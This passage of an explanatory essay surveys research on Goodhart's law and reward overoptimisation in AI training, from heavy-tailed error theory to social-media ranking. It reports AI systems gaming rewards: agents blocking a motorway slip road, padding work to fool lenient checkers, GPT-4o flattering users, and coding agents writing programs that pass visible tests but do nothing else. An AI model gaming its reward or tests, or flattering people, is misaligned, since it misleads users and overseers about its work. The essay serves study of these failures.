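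A rating of 10 requires a rare event. With normal errors, the most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, which is about 70 billion times as likely as an average book with an error of 10. With heavy-tailed errors, the average book with the huge error is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split, so almost all the books at the top of the list are there because of errors in their ratings.

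The problem would be hard to notice in ordinary use. The heavy-tailed measure is slightly better than the other up to a rating of 3, and only about one manuscript in sixty is rated higher. A publisher who tested both readers on a few dozen books could easily prefer the one who would later mislead her.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the results in both columns. If the error is independent of the true value and sufficiently light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its ordinary average. They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although only the earlier gain is lost.

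The tails also determine whether a common safeguard works. Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, to keep the chatbot close to behaviour on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence.

Suppose the original model's answers score above *x* with probability 1/*x*<sup>3</sup>. Changing one answer in 100 to one that scores above 1,000 adds about 10 or more to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Changing one answer in 100,000 to one that scores above a million adds as much, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 answers are unchanged, so the chatbot is no more useful than before. This trick doesn't work with light-tailed rewards, and if the errors are also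 independent of the true value, developers can get as much true value as they like by relaxing the KL penalty.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how well the proxy tracks the true objective among the options with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. In one of their cases, the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution like the one in the table). The true value rises, then drops sharply back to where it would be without optimisation, so their strong form includes cases where people end up no worse off than they began.

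They also calculate how selective people can safely be. With heavy-tailed errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the true objective may be counterproductive if people choose from less than about the top half of the options. Choosing safely from the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normal errors allow far stricter selection. With a correlation of 0.995, the proxy remains informative until people pick about one option in 5 billion trillion, whereas heavy-tailed errors could cause problems at the top tenth.

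The tail of the true value also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the true value and the measurement error both have power-law tails, and the true value's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extremes. For example, if a few start-ups are worth thousands of times as much as the rest, an investor who finds one that looks that good has probably found a real success. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the distinction between the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law to general-purpose AI, on the grounds that the AI's training objective is at best a proxy for what people want.

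### What it takes to end up worse off

None of the examples with independent errors leaves people worse off than when they started. If the error has nothing to do with quality, a better manuscript is at least as likely to pass any threshold as a worse one, so the manuscripts that pass are on average at least as good as the whole pile.

Thomas and Kwa make the same point in comments on their earlier essay *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, saying that optimisation cannot do unlimited harm when errors are independent of the true value. For cases where it can, they refer to Skalse and colleagues and to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who study what happens when pursuing one goal takes resources from another. Optimisation can therefore leave things worse than they were at the start only if there is a trade-off like this or some other link between the error and the true value, such as a measure that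 behaves differently at the extremes.

Such a link could arise in a restaurant guide if only bad restaurants bought fake reviews, and the worst bought the most because they had no other way to attract customers. The ratings might still be a fair guide to most restaurants in town, but a visitor who chose the highest-rated one would eat at one of the worst.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a result with this structure. In their example, the true value is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when the true value is lower. As the proxy score rises, the expected true value falls towards zero, the worst possible level. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>, options with proxy scores above 100 have an expected true value of about 0.0001. A lighter error tail makes the expected true value fall faster in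 this example, so tail thickness is no longer a reliable guide once the error depends on the true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further with an example in which the true value has no lower limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so the proxy looks unbiased and equally precise throughout. But the errors have heavier tails where the true value is lower, and as people select harder on the proxy, the expected true value falls without limit.

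Majka and El-Mhamdi also examine normal distributions with dependent errors. If *a* is the variance of the true value, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance, the expected true value changes in proportion to the proxy score at the rate

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

With equal variances and no covariance, this rate is one half, as before. They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which makes the rate always positive. The true value therefore keeps rising, even though its correlation with the proxy among the top scores falls to zero. The simple form of Goodhart's law holds here because the measure becomes less and less informative, but optimising it never does harm.

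When the error varies more than the true value, the rate can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point on the proxy lowers the true value by a quarter of a point from the start. In geometric terms, correlation between normal variables works like the cosine of an angle, and a negative correlation is an angle of more than 90 degrees. A normal distribution has no walls, so the proxy either helps or harms throughout. A rise followed by a fall requires something that acts as a wall, such as limited resources or errors that change with the true value.

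Such a fall can still happen with light tails when the errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, ordinary options have noisy scores and exceptional ones have perfectly accurate scores. Every distribution is light-tailed, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. But a very high score is far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a large positive error than from an exceptional option, so the gain vanishes under strong selection.

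In a more practical example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content. Their proxy for the user's satisfaction underestimated how quickly the user's taste shifts towards what the algorithm has already shown. Across all the versions, the proxy had a strong correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version with the highest proxy score achieved less than 2 per cent of the true satisfaction that the best version did. The simulated user is very simple, so the size of the loss can't be used to predict losses on real platforms.

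### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier essay by Garrabrant and sorts failures of this kind into four types by cause. A company choosing sites for windmills could encounter all four.

*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary measurement error. If the company picks the site with the highest reading, a chance gust probably raised that reading, so the wind there will be weaker than measured. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this problem affects every inexact measure.

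*Extremal* failure happens when selection moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The company may have found that wind gets stronger with height, but this relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A rule that worked on every hill it tested could therefore be badly wrong for a very tall tower.

*Causal* failure occurs when acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. For example, a company that builds hundreds of windmills in the windiest valley will slow the wind there.

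*Adversarial* failure involves other people with goals of their own. If landowners learn that the company pays more for windy land, some of them may put a fan beside the gauge. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a story about colonial India that they describe as only supposedly historical. In the story, the authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred the snakes to collect the reward, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

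For the reason given above, regressional failure with independent errors can't make things worse than a random choice, but the other three kinds of failure can. Regressional failure is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule to estimate how good an option probably is from its score and what is known about the errors. A publisher who knew that her reader's errors were heavy-tailed would use the table and choose a manuscript rated 3 over one rated 20. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the data come from the ordinary range, where the measure works.

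To find out which kind of failure to expect from reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined how two small open models scored tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with extreme scores, but giving the best one they found as one answer in 100 would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

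If the errors in these reward models were independent of quality, light tails would mean that harder optimisation kept improving the answers. But researchers at OpenAI had already measured a fall in quality when they optimised language models against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, and that pushing a language model towards answers the reward model overrates also brings out features that people dislike. They acknowledge that a better search might have found heavy tails.

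## Controlled experiments on trained systems

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the OpenAI experiment that found the fall in quality Kwa and colleagues tried to explain. Measuring such a fall takes a very large number of judgements about the true objective, and paying people to make them is expensive, so the experiment used a large reward model in place of people.

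This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It scored pairs of answers to the same request and labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation. All the networks were versions of GPT-3, so they were far weaker than current models.

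They raised the optimisation pressure with *best-of-n* sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself in small steps.

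One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, which most people would call a mistake. Averages over many questions are much less noisy, but they are still averages of one model's scores. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since their setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want. A fall in the gold score shows that the proxy and the gold model diverged under optimisation, but not how much people would have minded.

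### The shape of the curve

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The starting model's average score is zero, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The early gain is faster with a larger *α* and fades sooner with a larger *β*. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the best-of-*n* formula gives the following scores.

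| *d* | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

Overoptimisation begins at *d* = 5, but the answers become worse than the untouched model's only after *d* = 10, where the KL divergence is four times as large. In best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence grows so slowly with *n* that quadrupling it takes far more answers. A curve that peaked at 100 answers would return to zero at about five million. With the numbers in the table, even reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers to each question.

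Reinforcement learning can get there much sooner. Its curve returns to zero at 2.7 times the *d* of the peak, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A developer who trained for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would therefore lose the whole gain, if the formula held that far. The formula can't hold everywhere, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

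The best evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then fitted new results for up to 60,000. Since independent, normally distributed errors can't produce a fall, they attribute the fall mostly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

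Later researchers found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons between answers, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, which is the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than either exact formula.

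### What raises the peak

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines, and the trend was smooth enough for Gao and colleagues to predict a proxy's peak from its size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped a great deal.

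Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, models trained with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than models trained without one. The penalty only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of the penalty, using Pythia, a family of small open models. Training stayed stable with a well-tuned penalty. Without any penalty for diverging from the original model, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, at KL divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had not collapsed. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because stopping early also prevents a collapse. They also show that a KL limit safe for one model may be unsafe for another. Gao and colleagues had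 already found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare methods either.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They first proved a ceiling. If true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and certain independence conditions hold, then

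$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If *p* is 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons, the second term is 5.3, so the gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations, and optimising beyond a divergence of 5.3 can't raise that limit. A million comparisons would raise it only to 4.5. This supports the claim that optimisation stops helping, but it doesn't show that the gain then falls.

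In the experiments, the highest gain each proxy achieved grew roughly as the square root of log *M*, consistent with the ceiling. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line explained only 57 per cent. The first two fit too similarly to tell apart, but under either, each further improvement takes many times more data than the last. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels.

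Researchers can also collect fresh data in rounds, training a new proxy each time. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds should add *βd* log *k* to the final score. Going from two rounds to four would then add only as much as going from one to two. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested up to four rounds on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In each round they collected comparisons of the current model's answers, retrained the proxy and optimised again.

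Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round worked much better than using only the newest ones. Every method still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after four rounds, and models that had overoptimised early often failed to recover when training continued from them. A walker who takes new bearings can recover, because a bad step doesn't affect how well she can take the next one.

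### Do more capable systems do more harm?

Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model against the same proxy. The larger one, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so it showed no sign of exploiting the proxy sooner. Two sizes are very few, though, and Gao and colleagues point out that neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They expect that their curves might not hold for models that can.

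In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) got a more worrying result with nine proxies they wrote by hand for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. As the networks got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the network switched to a different kind of behaviour.

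In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys for everyone, and the proxy replaced journey time with average speed. Small networks let the car join, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but average journey time also rose because the people on the slip road were stuck.

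Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated after training, so checking the correlation wouldn't have revealed the problem either. As in the cure-cancer story, the early benefit came from weaker optimisers.

How much harm these agents did depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true objective. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced it. The true objective was cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The safer treatment used more insulin and cost more overall, so it counted as a failure, though many doctors would call it an improvement. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept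 both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it scored worse on the true objective because early restrictions are unpopular.

These simulations harmed nobody, and the only damage in the language-model experiments was worse answers. Marklund and colleagues describe most of the reward hacking in earlier research as benign, and say that designers can usually fix it by changing the objective. The experiments show that the early steps of the argument happen in trained systems, but not how large the losses would be if a system had real power over things people care about.

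For four of the nine proxies, the true reward didn't fall as the networks grew. One of these proxies rewarded an agent in the Atari game *Riverraid* for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew so much better that they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Another proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. With that proxy, both rewards rose together at first, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Longer training can therefore do harm even when using a larger network doesn't.

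*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, reports that larger models hacked their rewards less, and that a better-designed reward reduced hacking further. Even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with the improved reward and clean data, had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent. Larger models may hack less because they can often earn the reward by doing the task as intended. The large traffic networks had no legitimate way to match the average speed they got by blocking the slip road.

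### Choosing among answers when the truth is known

Researchers can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so they can measure a fall in accuracy without a gold model. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pairing. They scored every answer with reward models and simulated picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers.

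Best-of-*n* succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with averages *μ<sub>c</sub>* and *μ<sub>w</sub>* and standard deviations *σ<sub>c</sub>* and *σ<sub>w</sub>*. If correct answers score higher on average, picking the better of two answers helps. If wrong answers vary more, however, they will eventually supply the highest score, and accuracy will fall towards zero. The two sides draw level at roughly

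$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

For example, if correct answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, *n*\* is about 3,000. This kind of fall can happen without heavy tails. In one count, about 71 per cent of cases had the combination that leads to an eventual fall.

Even so, average accuracy kept rising. The table gives the results for one reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its last column covers only the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking.

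| Answers sampled | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, hacked cases |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 16.2% |
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 14.2% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 4.9% |

Three other reward models in the same results also improved on average all the way to 8,192 answers. For many problems, then, the theoretical fall would come only after more answers than a developer would pay for. On other problems the fall has already happened, but the average doesn't show it, so someone who watched only the middle column would keep sampling while accuracy on those problems collapsed.

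In other tests, the average itself falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew, but kept improving under a more cautious selection rule. Whether accuracy falls within a practical range of sample sizes evidently depends on the reward model and the selection rule.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tries to list the ways true reward can change as optimisation of a proxy increases. Its theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. In experiments with small Pythia proxies, true reward rose and then fell in some runs. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best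 choice was not to optimise at all.

They also state that the true score changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward is, which is too strong. Suppose answers outside the proxy's top 10 per cent are good, those between the top 10 and the top 1 per cent are bad, those between the top 1 and the top 0.1 per cent are good, and the rest are bad. The chance of picking a good answer is 91 per cent with one sample, 27 per cent with 30, 69 per cent with 300 and 5 per cent with 3,000. The statement holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, a developer who has found one peak can't be sure it is the only one.

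Some training runs show no fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found no consistent evidence of reward hacking after repeatedly training a model on preferences, with a reward model as the guide. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed little, and a test of truthfulness showed no systematic decline. This is weaker evidence than a steady gold score would be, since a model can get worse at what users want without getting worse at mathematics.

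### Rewards that a program can check

Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code. This removes the reward model, but the checker is still a proxy because it can accept bad work.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly at each step instead of estimating it with a gold model. They weakened the checker in seven realistic ways, trained models against each version and also scored every attempt with the exact checker. Models exploited the over-generous checkers by padding their work. With one of these checkers, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The test set had only 96 episodes, so chance may account for part of a drop that small.

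Researchers disagree about how much checker errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts studies in which training still worked with checkers that were wrong up to 20 per cent of the time with others in which a small amount of cheating grew during training or performance collapsed. Its own experiments suggest a reason. Hacking increased when the same trick worked on more of the problems, and this effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. The size of the training steps also affected whether hacking grew or shrank.

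The number of mistakes a checker makes is a poor measure of how safe it is to optimise against. If a checker wrongly accepts a random fifth of all answers, its mistakes give a model nothing consistent to learn. But if it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, the model learns to use that phrase, even if few answers contain it at first. In the same experiments, two repairs that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies that differed by as much as 38 percentage points.

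## Evidence from systems in public use

In experiments, researchers can compare the proxy with a gold model or an exact checker. Companies running products for millions of people rarely have either, so the evidence from public use is messier, though it does involve real users. Social media feeds, a withdrawn version of ChatGPT and AI coding agents are three cases with enough published detail to examine.

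### Feeds ranked by engagement

Most social media platforms order posts by predicted *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement is a proxy for the true objective, which is roughly that what the platform shows users leaves them and their society better off. Platforms use this proxy because they can record it constantly at almost no cost.

The early gain is well documented, at least in usage. Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently keep returning for longer than people with chronological ones. This suggests they get some benefit from the feed, although they may also return out of habit.

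YouTube has published an account of how its proxies failed. By 2011 its engineers knew that clicks were misleading. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click through several videos of fans discussing it in their bedrooms, and every click counted as a success. The engineers added viewing time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It trained a model to predict everyone's ratings and now treats time as valuable only if the viewer would give the video four or five stars. Even that proxy is incomplete because, as YouTube points out, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

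Facebook's replacement metric caused new problems. Fortune (2018) reported that in January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. The company was willing to accept less use of Facebook for this kind of change. By the end of that month, according to Fortune (2018), changes to the feed had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5 per cent.

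Facebook measured meaningful interactions with a points system. The broadcaster KEYT reported that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a reply to an event invitation 15. One of the emojis was an angry face, and an employee asked whether the extra weight given to emoji reactions would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post article based on leaked documents, adds that Facebook sometimes tried to demote a bad post by halving its score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top anyway.

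Critics thought the Post had exaggerated. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stressed that Facebook had given the same weight to all five new emojis, and the Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Anger therefore can't have dominated the feed as a whole. But a later change provided more direct evidence of harm than a count of emojis. When Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry emoji to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence.

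Facebook's users were just as active after the change, so the company evidently hadn't reached the stage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model where the spare resources are gone and any benefit to users would reduce engagement. YouTube hadn't reached that stage either when it demoted tabloid-style videos, since viewing time rose by 0.5 per cent over the next two and a half months.

Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, reports a similar result for its short videos. Users agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time when its older rules of thumb identified a video as matching their interests. The company trained a model on survey answers and tested it on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. But companies have a reason to publicise improvements that don't reduce engagement, so these examples can't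 show how often users' interests and engagement conflict.

### Experiments on engagement ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each tweet. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations.

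| Measure | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If anger were normally distributed, an average tweet in the engagement feed would be angrier than about 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological feed. Readers liked the engagement feed very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Using engagement as a proxy therefore seems to have done harm mainly in political content.

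*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, reports that the feeds participants arranged for themselves resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. If we take these participants at their word about what they wanted, ranking this material by engagement was worse for them than shuffling it.

What users say they want is also an imperfect proxy, at least for anyone who cares about how political opponents get on. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by stated preference, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

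These studies measured what people saw and how they immediately felt about it. Evidence of lasting harm is much weaker. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation and knowledge didn't change significantly. The chronological feeds contained less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

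*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why switching an algorithm off has so little effect. The researchers assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Testing for harm only by removing an algorithm could miss effects of this kind.

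A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful, and X's algorithm may serve aims besides engagement. Gauthier and colleagues also found no significant effect on wellbeing or on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Two experiments reduced affective polarisation by changing what the algorithm showed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024) re-ranked hostile political posts for 1,256 users of X over ten days, which changed warmth by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened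 by 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction reversed roughly two and a half years of growth.

On the full index of polarisation, though, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile. The new rankings had no measurable effect on wellbeing, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Daily use fell by less than 30 seconds on Facebook and Reddit and rose by about 20 seconds on X.

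Engagement ranking brings people back and promotes some material they say they don't want, but nobody has shown that it leaves users worse off overall than a chronological feed would. The best-known charge of serious harm, which Quanta Magazine repeated in 2020, is that YouTube radicalised viewers by recommending ever more extreme videos to keep them watching. But Milli and colleagues note that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

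### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened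 the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving a system more goals helps only if their weights are about right. Pinker replied to the cure-cancer story that real artefacts have many goals. GPT-4o also had many, and adding another made the model worse because it changed the balance among the rest.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and the company decided to rely on the evaluation and trial results. It has since called this the wrong decision.

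The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that also counts their ratings, whether or not the model is good for them. The testers were useful because they were judging something other than whether users liked the model.

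OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block future launches if a model had problems with personality or honesty, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try models early and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.

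Of the three cases, this one has the clearest before-and-after comparison, because users had one version, then another, then the first again. OpenAI judged the second version to be worse. The cause is less certain, because the company changed several things at once, and its explanation is an early assessment that does not compare models trained with and without the thumbs ratings. It also did not estimate how many people were harmed. The episode fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, but it gives only two points on that curve, and nobody outside the company can tell whether giving the ratings less weight would have made GPT-4o better.

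### Coding agents and their tests

AI agents now write programs too long for anyone to read properly, so developers rely on automated tests to check whether the software works. Passing the tests is a proxy for the true objective, which is software that does its job.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference with 30 programming tasks, from a data-reading tool of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but the researchers hid other tests that combined the features as a user would. For a database, one visible test might check sorting and another filtering, while a hidden test might require both together. The written instructions covered everything in the hidden tests.

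Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none closed the gap. Letting agents keep revising their work didn't reliably help, and the worst cases often became worse.

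Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Some agents clearly built programs that would pass the tests and do nothing else. Others may have tried to build the real thing and failed to make the parts work together, as an inexperienced programmer might. Either way, the developer gets a reassuring test report for software that doesn't work, but only the first group exploited the proxy.

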